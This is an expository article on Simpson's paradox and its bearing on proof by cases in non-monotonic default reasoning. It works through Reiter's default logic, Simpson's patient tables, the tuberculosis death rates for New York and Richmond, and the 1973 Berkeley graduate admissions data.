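# Simpson's paradox and proof by cases in default reasoning

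## Default rules, exceptions and conclusions drawn by cases

Simpson's paradox is a statistical pattern in which an association between two variables disappears or reverses when one splits a population into groups or combines the groups. For example, a treatment can have a higher success rate than no treatment among men and among women, yet show no advantage among all patients. The arithmetic is sound, but people ordinarily expect that whatever holds in each group will hold for the patients as a whole.

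Proof by cases lets us infer a conclusion from "A or B" when A and B each lead to it. The rule is undisputed when "leads to" means "always leads to". But much everyday knowledge consists of rules with exceptions, such as "birds fly", and reasoning with such rules is called default reasoning. In *Conditioning on disjunctive knowledge*, a 1989 paper that went online in 2013, Neufeld and Horton (2013) argued that proof by cases can go wrong in default reasoning, for reasons closely related to Simpson's paradox.

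### Tentative conclusions

Suppose all one knows about Tweety is that she is a bird. Birds generally fly, so one concludes that Tweety flies. If one then learns that Tweety is an emu, one withdraws the conclusion, even though Tweety is still a bird and birds still generally fly.

Kraus, Lehmann and Magidor point out in *Nonmonotonic Reasoning, Preferential Models and Cumulative Logics* that if certain premises warrant a mathematical conclusion, no additional premise will ever invalidate it. Logicians call this property monotony, and classical logic, the ordinary logic of mathematical proof, has it. The field that studies default reasoning is called non-monotonic logic because default reasoning lacks this property.

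Withdrawing a conclusion can take a lot of work, because other conclusions may depend on it. In a 1978 paper, the computer scientist Raymond Reiter imagined an automated travel consultant that, without other information, assumes a customer is starting from Palo Alto and plans a whole trip on that basis. If the customer turns out to be in Los Angeles, the consultant has to undo the first leg of the trip and possibly the last, and leave the rest alone.

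Reiter, in *On Reasoning by Default*, considered two ways to avoid these problems by stating "birds fly" more carefully in classical logic, and found that both fail. The first is to state that all birds fly, that penguins are birds and that penguins do not fly. These statements contradict one another as soon as there is a single penguin. The second is to build the exceptions into the rule, so that every bird that is not a penguin, not an ostrich, and so on, flies. This removes the contradiction but makes the rule useless. To conclude that Tweety flies, one would have to prove that she is none of the exceptions, which is impossible when all one knows is that she is a bird.

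### Reiter's default rule

Reiter's solution, which he published in full in 1980, was to leave classical logic as it is and add a new kind of inference rule. A default rule has three parts and the following shape:

prerequisite : justification / conclusion

It reads: if one has established the prerequisite, and the justification is consistent with everything one believes, then infer the conclusion. For birds the rule is

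bird : fly / fly

or, in words, "if it is a bird, and it is consistent to assume that it flies, infer that it flies". (Many authors put an M in front of the justification, for "it is consistent to assume".) In this rule the justification and the conclusion are the same sentence, which is the commonest arrangement.

To satisfy the prerequisite, one must have the information that Tweety is a bird, but the justification requires only that one have no information that she doesn't fly, so one need not check a list of exceptions. Reiter (1979), in *A Logic for Default Reasoning*, therefore described what one infers by default as beliefs, which later observations may modify or overturn. Neufeld and Horton say that such a default is in prerequisite form, because one cannot apply the rule until one has proved its condition.

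There is a difficulty in the words "consistent with everything one believes". What one believes includes whatever the default rules themselves are going to add, so applying one rule can remove the ground for another. Reiter dealt with this by defining an extension, which is a set of beliefs that a reasoner could reasonably settle on, using the default rules as far as consistency allows. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Non-monotonic Logic* (2001), a set of sentences E is an extension of some facts and default rules when E is the union of a series of sets E₀, E₁, E₂ and so on, where

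E₀ = the facts

Eₙ₊₁ = all classical consequences of Eₙ, together with the conclusion of every default rule whose prerequisite is in Eₙ and whose justification E does not contradict

The definition is circular because the finished set E appears in the instructions for building it. One therefore has to guess a set and check whether the construction reproduces it, rather than compute E directly from the facts.

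In the Tweety example, the only fact is that she is a bird. The guess E contains "bird", "fly" and whatever follows from them. The construction starts from "bird", so the rule's prerequisite holds. Since E does not contain "Tweety does not fly", the construction adds "fly" and then has nothing more to add. The result matches E, so the guess is right. A guess containing only "bird" and what follows from it would fail, because a reasoner may not leave an applicable default unused and the construction would still add "fly".

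Some sets of rules have no extension. One example is the rule "if it is consistent to assume that the shop is open, infer that it is closed". If a set of sentences contains "the shop is closed", the rule does not apply, and nothing else justifies including that sentence. If the set does not contain it, the rule applies and requires it. When each rule's justification is the same as its conclusion, as in "birds fly", at least one extension always exists, and there may be several.

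### Emus, and the preference for specific information

An emu gives two. Let the facts be that Edna is an emu and that all emus are birds, and let there be two default rules:

bird : fly / fly

emu : not fly / not fly

Edna is an emu and therefore a bird, so the prerequisites of both the bird rule and the emu rule hold. If we guess that she flies, the bird rule supplies "fly", the emu rule cannot apply because its justification contradicts the guessed set E, and E passes the check. If we guess that she does not fly, the emu rule applies, the bird rule is blocked, and the set again passes. Reiter's definition therefore admits one extension in which Edna flies and another in which she does not, and it favors neither.

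Poole's *The Effect of Knowledge on Belief* explains why it is too cautious to accept only what appears in every extension, which would leave open whether Edna flies. Every emu is a bird, so whenever the emu rule could apply, the bird rule conflicts with it. If such conflicts were always left unresolved, nobody could ever use the rule that emus do not fly, and there would be no point in stating it.

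The usual remedy is specificity, the principle that a rule about a narrower class takes precedence over a conflicting rule about a wider one. Emus are a narrower class than birds, so the emu rule applies and we conclude that Edna does not fly. Default logic can include this principle if we rank the rules and keep only the extension that uses the preferred one. But ranking by hand is tedious, and Poole (1985), in *On the Comparison of Theories*, looked for a test that would find the narrower rule from the meaning of the statements alone.

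Poole's test compares explanations. An explanation of an answer is a set of defaults that is consistent with the facts and, together with them, implies the answer. One explanation is more specific than another if every possible fact that would make it work would also make the other work, leaving aside facts that imply the answer by themselves. For example, the fact "Edna is an emu" is enough for the explanation that she does not fly and, since emus are birds, also for the explanation that she flies. The fact "Edna is a bird" is enough only for the explanation that she flies. The explanation that she does not fly is therefore more specific, so the test favours the conclusion that Edna does not fly.

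The test also works where the narrower class lies only typically inside the wider one. In Poole's example, university students are typically adults, adults are typically employed, and students are typically not employed. We should conclude that Fred, a student, is not employed, even though "students are adults" is itself a rule with exceptions. The test does not resolve every conflict, however. Dick is both a Quaker and a Republican. Quakers are typically pacifists, while Republicans typically favour a strong defence, and people who favour a strong defence are typically not pacifists. Neither "Dick is a Quaker" nor "Dick is a Republican" alone makes the explanation based on the other applicable, so Poole's system gives an ambiguous answer, which seems right on that information.

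In the later paper, Poole stated the idea behind specificity as a minimum requirement on any default: if p's are q's by default, and p is all one knows about an individual, one should conclude q. Edna does not count against the rule that birds fly, because one knows more about her than that she is a bird.

### Proof by cases, with and without exceptions

A schoolbook example of proof by cases shows that for any whole number n, the product of n and n + 1 is even. If n is even, the product has an even factor. If n is odd, then n + 1 is even, and the product has an even factor again. Every whole number is even or odd, so the claim holds, and at no point does one have to know which kind of number n is. In general form:

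A leads to C

B leads to C

A or B

therefore C

Proof by cases is valid in classical logic because "A leads to C" there means that C is true whenever A is, without exception. The same holds for B, so if at least one of A and B is true, C is true.

Proof by cases can also be applied to rules that say "typically leads to" instead of "leads to". If A's are typically C and B's are typically C, can we conclude that something that is A or B is typically C? The encyclopedia's entry on non-monotonic logic lists this principle, under the name Or, among the core properties that logicians expect of default reasoning. An appealing argument for it is that someone who knows only that A or B is true would conclude C on learning either one, so waiting to find out which is true seems pointless.

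Poole gives an argument by cases that an arbitrary individual, about which nothing is known, is not an emu. If it is a bird, then by default it flies, and emus do not fly, so it is not an emu. If it is not a bird, it is not an emu either. Nearly all the systems Poole examined reach this conclusion, which looks harmless because emus are rare.

Repeating the step that ruled out the emu causes trouble. Suppose Tweety is a bird, and birds by default fly, are of a certain size and nest in trees. Emus and penguins do not fly, hummingbirds are exceptionally small and sandpipers nest on the ground, so Tweety is none of these. If every remaining kind except the canary is exceptional in some respect, the reasoner concludes that Tweety is a canary. If canaries are exceptional too, the reasoner has ruled out every kind of bird, and the resulting conflict among the defaults undoes even the original conclusion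 that Tweety flies. This failure comes from combining many default conclusions, and proof by cases need not share it. It does show that steps that look safe individually, and would be safe in classical logic, need separate justification when rules have exceptions.

Proof by cases is harder to defend for default rules than its appeal suggests. "All A's are C" is a statement about each A, so it still covers every A in a larger group. "A's are typically C" allows exceptions among the A's, and there may be exceptions among the B's as well. The two default rules don't determine what share of the combined group, the things that are A or B or both, these exceptions make up. Neufeld and Horton traced the problem to the word "typical" and asked how one picks out the typical member of "A or B". Someone who walks into one of two classrooms, without knowing which, and meets a student there learns that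 the student belongs to one class or the other. Someone who meets a student in a crowd drawn from both classes learns the same thing, but the two people may have good reason to expect different kinds of student.

### Shares within a group

Questions of this sort become clearer with numbers. The conditional probability of C given A, written p(C | A), is the share of the A's that are C, if one picks an individual at random from a population. Imagine an aviary with 20 birds, of which 4 are emus. None of the emus flies, and of the 16 other birds 15 fly, the last having a broken wing. Then

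p(fly | bird) = 15/20 = 0.75

p(fly | emu) = 0/4 = 0

p(fly | bird but not emu) = 15/16, or about 0.94

The group in which one counts goes to the right of the bar and the property one counts goes to the left, and swapping them changes the answer. None of the emus fly, so p(not fly | emu) is 1. Of the 5 birds that do not fly, 4 are emus, so p(emu | not fly) is 4/5. Dividing the probability that an individual has both properties by the probability that it is in the group gives the same figures without a headcount. For p(emu | not fly), 4/20 divided by 5/20 is 4/5.

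Conditional probabilities are like default conclusions in that learning more about a case can change which one applies without making the earlier one wrong. When we learn that a bird is an emu, the probability that it flies drops from 0.75 to 0, but 0.75 is still the right figure for birds in general. Unlike a probability, "birds typically fly" is not a matter of degree, and it could mean that more than half of all birds fly, that nearly all do, or that birds fly more often than other things. Much of the argument about proof by cases depends on which meaning one chooses.

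### Where the subject came from

Statisticians studied the problem long before logicians did. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Simpson's Paradox* (2021) traces the reversal of associations to papers by Karl Pearson in 1899 and George Udny Yule in 1903. Morris Cohen and Ernest Nagel set an example of it as an exercise for logic students in 1934. The paradox is named after E. H. Simpson, whose short 1951 paper discussed how to interpret tables that show such reversals. Default logic grew out of work in artificial intelligence in the late 1970s, and many consider it to have matured with a 1980 special issue of the journal *Artificial Intelligence*. Neufeld and Horton, both then at the University of New Brunswick, connected the two subjects in 1989 by using a small example about arts and science students to test the default logics of the day. They acknowledged that Ronald Loui had made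 similar observations in a doctoral thesis the year before, and had added that proof by cases conflicts with specificity in default logic.

In Simpson's own figures, a treatment helps both men and women but makes no difference to patients as a whole. A doctor who knows a patient's sex would presumably give the treatment, whichever sex it is. A doctor who does not know it, and who looks up the success rate for all patients, finds no reason to, despite knowing that the patient is a man or a woman. The difficulty is what to conclude about an individual when the results for each group differ from the result for the groups combined.

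## How an association reverses when groups are combined

Simpson's example concerns 52 patients, of whom 40 received a treatment and 12 did not. Simpson (1951), in *The Interpretation of Interaction in Contingency Tables*, sorted them by sex and by whether they survived:

| | Treated | Untreated |
|---|---|---|
| Men | 8 of 13 survived (62%) | 4 of 7 survived (57%) |
| Women | 12 of 27 survived (44%) | 2 of 5 survived (40%) |
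| All patients | 20 of 40 survived (50%) | 6 of 12 survived (50%) |

Among both men and women, treated patients survived more often than untreated patients, yet the survival rate for all patients combined was 50 per cent with or without treatment. The counts in the bottom row are the sums of those in the two rows above it, so this is not a counting error.

Women in this example survive less often than men, whether treated or not, and they make up 27 of the 40 treated patients but only 5 of the 12 untreated ones. The treated group therefore had worse prospects to begin with, which exactly cancels the benefit of the treatment in the combined figures.

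### Overall rates as weighted averages

Of the 40 treated patients, 20 survived: 8 men and 12 women. The men contribute 8/40 to the overall rate, which equals 8/13 (the survival rate of treated men) times 13/40 (the share of men among the treated). Doing the same for the women, and then for the untreated patients, gives

p(survive | treated) = 8/13 × 13/40 + 12/27 × 27/40 = 0.50

p(survive | untreated) = 4/7 × 7/12 + 2/5 × 5/12 = 0.50

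Each overall rate is an average of the men's rate and the women's rate, weighted by the shares of men and women in the group. Women make up 27/40 (about 0.68) of the treated group but only 5/12 (about 0.42) of the untreated group, so their lower rate counts for more in the treated group's average.

If the treated and untreated groups had the same proportion of men, the treated group would have to have the higher overall survival rate. For example, if 20 out of every 52 patients in each group were men, as in the whole set of patients, the overall survival rates would be 51 per cent with treatment and 47 per cent without.

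A little algebra separates the effect of the treatment from the effect of the weights. Let T₁ and T₂ be the survival rates of treated men and treated women, U₁ and U₂ the rates of untreated men and untreated women, a the share of men among the treated and b the share of men among the untreated. Then the overall treated rate minus the overall untreated rate is

[a(T₁ − U₁) + (1 − a)(T₂ − U₂)] + (a − b)(U₁ − U₂)

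The part in square brackets is the average benefit of treatment to men and women, and the last term comes entirely from the different make-up of the two groups. In Simpson's table these are about +4.4 and −4.4 percentage points, so the overall difference is zero.

Simpson chose 52 patients because he first used the same numbers to describe a pack of cards. A baby has played with the pack and made some cards dirty, preferring red cards to black and court cards (king, queen and knave) to plain ones. Among the dirty cards, 8 of the 13 plain cards and 4 of the 7 court cards are red. Among the clean cards, 12 of the 27 plain cards and 2 of the 5 court cards are red. Plain cards are thus more often red than court cards in both groups, although half of each kind are red in the full pack. Simpson thought the combined table gave the sensible answer for the cards, but he doubted that anyone could call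 the treatment worthless when it helped both men and women. The same numbers can therefore support different conclusions, and choosing between them takes knowledge that is not in the table.

Simpson's immediate aim was to refute a rule, held by some authors of his day, that two tables can safely be added together if the association is equally strong in both. He measured strength by the factor by which a treatment changes the ratio of deaths to survivals. The arithmetic is easier to follow with the inverse ratio, the odds of survival. Treatment multiplies these odds by exactly 1.2 in both groups, raising them from 4/3 to 8/5 among men and from 2/3 to 12/15 among women. In the combined table the odds are 1 with or without treatment, so the factor is 1 and there is no association.

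### Tuberculosis in New York and Richmond

In Simpson's invented figures the association disappears. It changes direction in the real death rates that Cohen and Nagel used for their exercise. Røislien and Kvaløy (2021), in *Simpsons paradoks*, identify them as deaths from tuberculosis in New York and Richmond in 1910. Malinas and Bigelow, in *Notes to Simpson's Paradox*, reprint the figures, but their totals do not quite match their rows, apparently because of copying slips such as 127,268 for 127,628. Adding up the rows gives the following table, with deaths per 100,000 people in brackets:

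| | New York | Richmond |
|---|---|---|
| White residents | 8,365 deaths among 4,675,174 (179) | 131 deaths among 80,895 (162) |
| Black residents | 513 deaths among 91,709 (559) | 155 deaths among 46,733 (332) |
| All residents | 8,878 deaths among 4,766,883 (186) | 286 deaths among 127,628 (224) |

Both white and Black residents died of tuberculosis at a lower rate in Richmond than in New York, but Richmond's overall tuberculosis death rate was higher. The argument "lower in Richmond for white people, lower in Richmond for Black people, therefore lower in Richmond" looks like proof by cases, and its conclusion is false.

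Black residents had much higher death rates than white residents in both cities, and they made up about 37 per cent of Richmond's population but 2 per cent of New York's. By the algebra used for Simpson's table, New York's higher rates within each group raise its overall rate by 21 deaths per 100,000 relative to Richmond's, but its much smaller proportion of Black residents lowers it by 59, leaving it 38 below Richmond's. If New York had had Richmond's mix of residents and kept its own death rates within each group, its overall rate would have been about 318 deaths per 100,000, compared with Richmond's 224.

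The same thing can happen with more than two groups. Røislien and Kvaløy describe figures from March 2020 in which the share of people with Covid-19 who died was twice as high in Italy as in China, even though it was higher in China in every age group from the twenties to the eighties. Covid-19 is most dangerous to the old, and a larger share of Italy's patients were old.

### When a reversal can occur

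The last term of the formula, (a − b)(U₁ − U₂), is zero if the two groups have the same make-up, because then a equals b. It is also zero if untreated men and untreated women do equally well. A reversal can therefore occur only if the splitting variable, such as sex or race, is related to both the treatment and the outcome.

Lindley and Novick stated a necessary condition for this kind of reversal in 1981, and Mittal, who found problems in their argument, gave a new proof in 1991. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's version, if treatment is positively associated with success in the whole population but not among men or among women, then one sex is both more likely to succeed and more likely to get the treatment than the other.

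The two cities fit this pattern if Richmond replaces the treatment and death replaces success. Across both cities, Black residents had a higher death rate than white residents (483 against 179 per 100,000) and were far more likely to live in Richmond (34 per cent against 2 per cent). In Simpson's table, the treatment shows a benefit among men and among women that disappears in the total, so the group that survives more often should get the treatment less often. Men survive more often than women (12 of 20 against 14 of 32) but get the treatment less often (13 of 20 against 27 of 32).

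These relations are necessary for a reversal but do not guarantee one, because the difference in make-up may be too small to outweigh the differences within the groups. Whether a reversal is possible also depends on the four subgroup rates. An overall rate can't be higher than the highest subgroup rate or lower than the lowest, so the overall survival rate of Simpson's treated patients must lie between 44 and 62 per cent, and that of the untreated between 40 and 57 per cent, whatever the numbers of men and women. Since these ranges overlap, either overall rate can be higher. If the lowest treated rate were above the highest untreated rate, the ranges would not overlap, and no group sizes could produce a reversal.

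Whenever the ranges overlap, some choice of group sizes produces a reversal, as Mittal showed. Suppose we keep Simpson's four survival rates but have ten times as many treated women and ten times as many untreated men. Now 45 per cent of treated patients survive (128 of 283), compared with 56 per cent of untreated patients (42 of 75). The treatment still helps men and women as much as before, but the totals alone make it look harmful.

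An experimenter can prevent such a reversal by giving the treatment to the same proportion of men as of women. When the sample is large, random assignment makes these proportions roughly equal, and it does the same for characteristics that nobody recorded. One can also rescale the data afterwards so that the groups have equal sizes. Malinas points out in *A Logically Benign, Empirically Treacherous Hydra* that this prevents reversals only for the particular split used in the rescaling. Rescaling the data for the same patients by a different split can lead to the opposite conclusion.

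### Appearing, reversing and overshooting

The encyclopedia distinguishes three forms of the paradox. In Yule's association paradox, two variables are unassociated within each group but associated when the groups are combined. For example, people who sleep in their clothes tend to wake up with headaches, but the association vanishes among people who drank the same amount the night before.

In a made-up example, people sleep in their clothes on 10 of 100 sober nights and 80 of 100 drunken nights. Whether clothed or undressed, 10 per cent of sober sleepers and 80 per cent of drunken sleepers wake up with a headache, so clothes make no difference to the headache rate on either kind of night. In the combined figures, however, 65 of 90 clothed sleepers have headaches (72 per cent), compared with 25 of 110 undressed sleepers (23 per cent).

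Association reversal occurs when the groups all show an association in the same direction, or all show none, and the combined population does not match them. Examples include the New York and Richmond deaths, where the association changes direction, and Simpson's patients, where it disappears. In Yule's case, the groups show no association but the combined population does.

The most general form is the amalgamation paradox, which Good and Mittal described in 1987. It occurs when the association in the whole population is stronger than in every group, or weaker than in every group, even if its direction stays the same. Suppose, again with Simpson's survival rates, that 130 men and 27 women are treated and 7 men and 50 women are not. Treatment adds about 4 percentage points to the survival rate of each sex. But 59 per cent of all treated patients survive, compared with 42 per cent of all untreated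 patients, a difference of about 16 points.

The amalgamation paradox can occur under one measure of association but not another. Suppose that 100 men and 100 women receive a treatment, and another 100 men and 100 women do not, so the groups are balanced. Among men, 80 recover with treatment and 50 without. Among women, 50 recover with treatment and 20 without. The treatment raises the recovery rate by 30 percentage points among men, among women and overall. But it multiplies the odds of recovery by 4 among men and by 4 among women, and by only about 3.4 overall. Good and Mittal proved that balanced groups rule out the paradox for several common measures, including the difference between rates, but not for the odds ratio.

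Authors disagree about which of these cases deserve the name "Simpson's paradox". Sarkar and Bandyopadhyay (2021), in *Simpson's Paradox: A Singularity of Statistical and Inductive Inference*, list the possible combinations of results for two groups and their total. In each of the three tables the first rate can be higher than the second, equal to it or lower, which makes 27 combinations, all of which can occur. They count only four as paradoxical, those in which both groups show a clear difference in the same direction and the total does not show that difference. This definition excludes Yule's case, because neither group shows a difference. They also note that Mittal's definition is loose enough to include the case where there is no association anywhere. The narrower definition is more relevant to reasoning by cases, because a proof by cases needs a conclusion that holds in each case.

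### Before Simpson

Simpson called the danger of combining tables well known and cited a textbook by Maurice Kendall, whose example has a positive association in one group, a negative one in the other and none in the total. Simpson added what he called "a more curious case", which is more surprising because the association has the same direction in both groups.

Yule, whose 1903 paper was one of the first on the subject, also gave it a chapter in a textbook, *An Introduction to the theory of statistics*. There he calls an association in the whole population a "total association" and an association in part of it a "partial association". He uses "illusory association" for a link between two attributes that exists only because each is associated with a third. He also warns that an observed association does not by itself show whether the relation is direct or due to "fluctuations of sampling".

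According to Røislien and Kvaløy, Simpson wrote his paper as notes while he was a doctoral student between 1945 and 1947, and published it only because his supervisor needed something to cite. Colin Blyth coined the name "Simpson's paradox" in 1972.

### How often reversals occur

In 2009 Pavlides and Perlman estimated how common reversals are by randomly generating tables that sort people by treatment, outcome and sex. Each table has eight cells, and the shares of people in them add up to 1. They drew the shares from two distributions. One makes every possible set of shares equally likely, and the other, the Jeffreys prior, more often produces tables in which some cells are nearly empty. The encyclopedia reports that the estimated probability of a reversal was below 3 per cent under both distributions. The exact probability under the first is 1 in 60.

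This low estimate applies to random tables, but real tables do not arise at random. For example, when doctors give a treatment mainly to their sickest patients, severity is related to both treatment and outcome, as a reversal requires. An estimate for real medical records would have to account for how doctors choose which patients to treat.

The estimate also concerns a single split, and most data can be split in many ways. Malinas describes an imaginary drug trial in which 105 of 195 treated patients recover (54 per cent), compared with 40 of 90 untreated ones (44 per cent). The association reverses when he divides the patients by sex, since treated patients then recover less often than untreated ones among both men (27 per cent against 33) and women (64 against 67). It does not reverse when he divides the same patients by age, since treated patients recover more often both among those under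 fifty (57 per cent against 33) and among the rest (53 against 50). Someone who tries enough characteristics therefore has a much better chance of finding a reversal than 1 in 60.

Downey (2021), in *In Search Of*, searched for reversals in real opinion data by trying different groupings, and found several. At every level of education, support for legal abortion, at least under some conditions, fell over time, but overall support rose because more people reached the higher levels of education. Older people are less likely than younger people to approve of interracial marriage, but among people born in the same decade, approval rises with age. Because Downey was searching for reversals, these examples don't show how common they are, but they do show that large, ordinary data sets contain them and that changes in the make-up of a population over time are one source.

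### Reversals by chance

In a small sample, the splitting variable and the treatment can be related by chance alone. Dong, Cai and Zhao, in *Simpson's Paradox Beyond Confounding*, therefore distinguish an association in the observed sample from a correlation in the underlying probabilities. Suppose a coin toss decides who gets a treatment. Sex and treatment are then uncorrelated, but most of the women in a small trial may still end up in the treated group. If they do, the trial can show a reversal even though sex had no influence on who got the treatment. Dong and colleagues add that this is unlikely in a sufficiently large sample.

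A puzzle that Martin Gardner published in 1976, which Sarkar and Bandyopadhyay reprint, shows that an association can reverse even when the numbers are small. Two tables each hold a black hat and a grey hat containing poker chips, and the aim is to draw a blue chip. On the first table, 5 of the 11 chips in the black hat are blue (45 per cent), against 3 of 7 in the grey hat (43 per cent). On the second, 6 of 9 are blue in the black hat (67 per cent), against 9 of 14 in the grey hat (64 per cent). The black hat is the better choice at either table. But if we pour the two black hats together and the two grey hats together, 11 of 20 chips from the black hats are blue (55 per cent), against 12 of 21 from the grey hats (57 per cent). If just one of the blue chips in the grey hats had been white, the black hats would have been ahead in the total as well. A reversal in a sample this small may be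 very weak evidence about the wider population.

Reversals can also come and go as data accumulate. Sarkar and Bandyopadhyay proved that there are infinite sequences of tables, each made by adding new cases to the one before, in which a reversal appears, disappears, appears in the opposite direction and disappears, in an endless cycle. They compare this with non-monotonic reasoning, since new data may require us to withdraw a conclusion that was reasonable on the earlier data. The theorem shows only that such sequences are possible. In a growing random sample from a fixed population, the share of cases in each cell approaches its population value, so a clear reversal in the population will eventually appear in the sample and persist. But data on an epidemic do not come from a fixed population, and Sarkar and Bandyopadhyay say it is unclear whether the Covid-19 reversal between Italy and China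 would persist in later figures.

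## The Berkeley graduate admissions data

The best-known real example of Simpson's paradox comes from the University of California, Berkeley, where 8,442 men and 4,321 women applied for graduate study starting in autumn 1973. The university admitted about 44 per cent of the men and 35 per cent of the women. Peter Bickel, Eugene Hammel and J. W. O'Connell analysed the figures in *Sex Bias in Graduate Admissions* (*Science*, 1975) and found that the men's advantage disappeared when they compared men and women who had applied to the same department.

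### Looking for a biased department

Many textbooks say that Berkeley was one of the first universities to be sued for sex discrimination, and that the statistics defeated the suit. The Refsmmat Report's *Simpson's Paradox and Statistical Urban Legends* (2016) found no such lawsuit. Bickel, a statistician at Berkeley, told the *Wall Street Journal* only that the associate dean of the graduate school thought someone might sue. In the interview *A Random Walk with Drift* (2011), Bickel instead recalled that Hammel, the associate dean, feared the government would cut the university's funding on the grounds that it was biased.

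Hammel had found strong evidence of bias in the admissions figures. Because each department chose its own students, he then looked for the departments responsible, but he could not find them. Bickel told him that the two findings did not contradict each other, and gave an example of what Bickel later learned was Simpson's paradox.

### The campus totals

The simplest test treats the whole campus as a single admissions office and assumes that men and women had the same chance of admission. Berkeley admitted 41 per cent of all applicants. At that rate, about 1,770 women would have got in, roughly 280 more than did. Under that assumption, a gap this large would arise by chance about once in 10²⁶ tries, according to The Refsmmat Report.

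That rules out luck, but it does not show that anyone preferred men. Concluding that from the totals requires assuming that the men and women were equally qualified and applied to departments that were equally hard to enter. The second assumption was false, because women tended to apply to departments that admitted a small percentage of applicants, such as English, and men to departments that admitted a large percentage, such as mechanical engineering.

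Zeitler, in *Causality, AI and Ethics*, quotes the analogy that Bickel and his co-authors used to explain this. Fish of the same size swim towards a net with two sizes of mesh. If the females mostly try the small mesh and the males mostly try the large one, more males will get through, even though males and females have the same chance of getting through any given mesh.

### Department by department

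The applicants had applied to 101 departments and interdepartmental majors, and the authors tested for bias in 85 of them. For each department, the test compares the number of women admitted with the number expected if the department admitted men and women at the same rate. Four departments admitted significantly fewer women than expected, and six admitted significantly fewer men. Some later accounts, including *Why Fairness Cannot Be Automated* (2020), a study of European discrimination law, overlook those four and report no significant bias against women in any department. But one should expect a few significant results by chance in 85 tests.

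Separate tests can miss a small bias that many departments share, because a single department may have too few applicants to reveal it. Bickel and his coauthors therefore also pooled the evidence. One way to do this is to add up the differences between the actual and expected number of women admitted in each department and test the total. The Mantel-Haenszel test works this way, and Bickel said in the interview that one of their tests later turned out to be equivalent to it.

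They also combined the departments' p-values using a method developed by the statistician R. A. Fisher. A p-value is the probability that chance alone would produce a result at least as extreme as the one observed. Fisher's method multiplies the p-values together and checks whether the product is smaller than chance would explain. The pooled evidence showed a small but statistically significant bias in favour of women.

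### The six largest departments

Figures for the six largest departments are public, although the university removed the departments' names. These six received 4,526 applications, just over a third of the total. The counts below come from the textbook *A First Course in Causal Inference* (2023):

| Department | Men applying | Men admitted | Women applying | Women admitted | Rate for both sexes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
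| A | 825 | 512 (62%) | 108 | 89 (82%) | 64% |
| B | 560 | 353 (63%) | 25 | 17 (68%) | 63% |
| C | 325 | 120 (37%) | 593 | 202 (34%) | 35% |
| D | 417 | 138 (33%) | 375 | 131 (35%) | 34% |
| E | 191 | 53 (28%) | 393 | 94 (24%) | 25% |
| F | 373 | 22 (6%) | 341 | 24 (7%) | 6% |
| All six | 2,691 | 1,198 (45%) | 1,835 | 557 (30%) | 39% |

Departments A and B admitted nearly two-thirds of their applicants, while the other four admitted about a third or fewer. Of the men, 51 per cent applied to A or B, compared with 7 per cent of the women.

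As with Simpson's patients, each overall rate is a weighted average. Taking the departments in order from A to F, the men's rate is

0.62 × 0.307 + 0.63 × 0.208 + 0.37 × 0.121 + 0.33 × 0.155 + 0.28 × 0.071 + 0.06 × 0.139 = 0.45

and the women's rate is

0.82 × 0.059 + 0.68 × 0.014 + 0.34 × 0.323 + 0.35 × 0.204 + 0.24 × 0.214 + 0.07 × 0.186 = 0.30

In each product, the first number is the department's admission rate for that sex, and the second is the share of that sex's applicants who applied to the department. Department A contributes 19 percentage points to the men's overall rate but 5 to the women's, even though it admitted women at a much higher rate.

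The women's choice of departments is enough to produce the whole gap. If each department had admitted men and women at the same rate, shown in the last column, then 45 per cent of the men and 30 per cent of the women would still have got in. The gap would have been nearly 16 points, slightly wider than the actual 14.

Giving men and women the same weights also removes the effect of these choices. The University of Pennsylvania's *Sex Bias in Graduate Admissions?* reproduces such a calculation from the textbook *Statistics*, by Freedman, Pisani and Purves. They weighted each department's admission rates by its total number of applicants, which gives 39 per cent for men and 43 per cent for women. *Why Fairness Cannot Be Automated* recommends this kind of summary over the significance tests in the 1975 paper, because a significance test does not measure how large a difference is, and with enough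 applicants even a trivial difference becomes statistically significant.

However, the four-point advantage for women depends heavily on the choice of weights. If women had applied to the departments in the same proportions as men, and kept their own admission rate in each, 52 per cent of them would have been admitted, compared with 45 per cent of the men. If men had instead applied in the same proportions as women, and kept their own rates, 30 per cent of them would have been admitted, the same percentage as for women.

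Department A accounts for most of this variation, because it had by far the largest difference in admission rates between the sexes and received 31 per cent of the men's applications but only 6 per cent of the women's. It admitted about 19 more women than it would have at equal rates, while the other five departments together admitted about 4 fewer. The net surplus of 15 women is not statistically significant, since chance alone would typically move the total by about 12 in either direction. The data from the six departments are therefore good evidence that the gap in the totals came from where people applied, but only weak evidence of a general preference for women.

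### What the authors concluded

Bickel, Hammel and O'Connell concluded that the admissions committees had been fair on the whole, and that the gap in the campus totals came from earlier stages of education. *Causal Reasoning for Algorithmic Fairness* (2018) quotes their claim that women are "shunted by their socialisation and education" towards fields that are generally more crowded and less well funded, and that often offer poorer job prospects. The admissions figures contain no direct evidence for this account of why women applied where they did, and other explanations fit the same figures. For example, women may have avoided some departments that were easy to enter because those departments had a reputation for treating women badly.

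The figures do not include applicants' qualifications. If the few women who applied to department A were much stronger candidates than the men, a fair committee would have admitted them at a higher rate, and equal rates would have been a sign of discrimination. The men could also have been the stronger candidates. Comparing admission rates within a department assumes that its male and female applicants were equally strong, and the figures provide no way to test that.

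Maxwell and Jones (1976), in *Female and Male Admission to Graduate School*, used statistical adjustments to make the men and women in their own admissions data more comparable. In four of the cases they examined, they found no evidence that an applicant's sex had affected the decision. Wherever they found an advantage, it went to the sex with fewer applicants to that programme. They warned against generalising from their results, but the six Berkeley departments fit the pattern. In each, the sex with fewer applicants had the higher admission rate (women in A, B, D and F, men in C and E). This may be a coincidence, since only the difference in department A is too large to attribute to chance. It could also mean that applicants to a field in which their sex is in the minority are stronger on average, or that committees prefer the minority.

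*Causal Reasoning for Algorithmic Fairness* argues that even if every committee was fair, one can still judge the overall result unfair because of whatever led women and men to choose different departments. Whether an inquiry into discrimination should compare applicants within departments depends on what the inquiry is meant to find out.

Bhadane, Mooij and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting the Berkeley Admissions data*, compared several causal definitions of a fair decision. They found that the definitions are not all equivalent, but that their statistical tests are the same in the Berkeley case, so the admissions figures cannot help anyone choose between the definitions.

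### An incomplete reversal

Neufeld and Horton call the Berkeley study possibly the best-known instance of Simpson's paradox, "though not complete". In a complete reversal, a finding holds in every department but fails for the campus as a whole. No finding at Berkeley meets this condition, although the campus totals are still misleading. Departments C and E admitted men at a slightly higher rate than women, and four of the 85 departments admitted significantly fewer women than expected.

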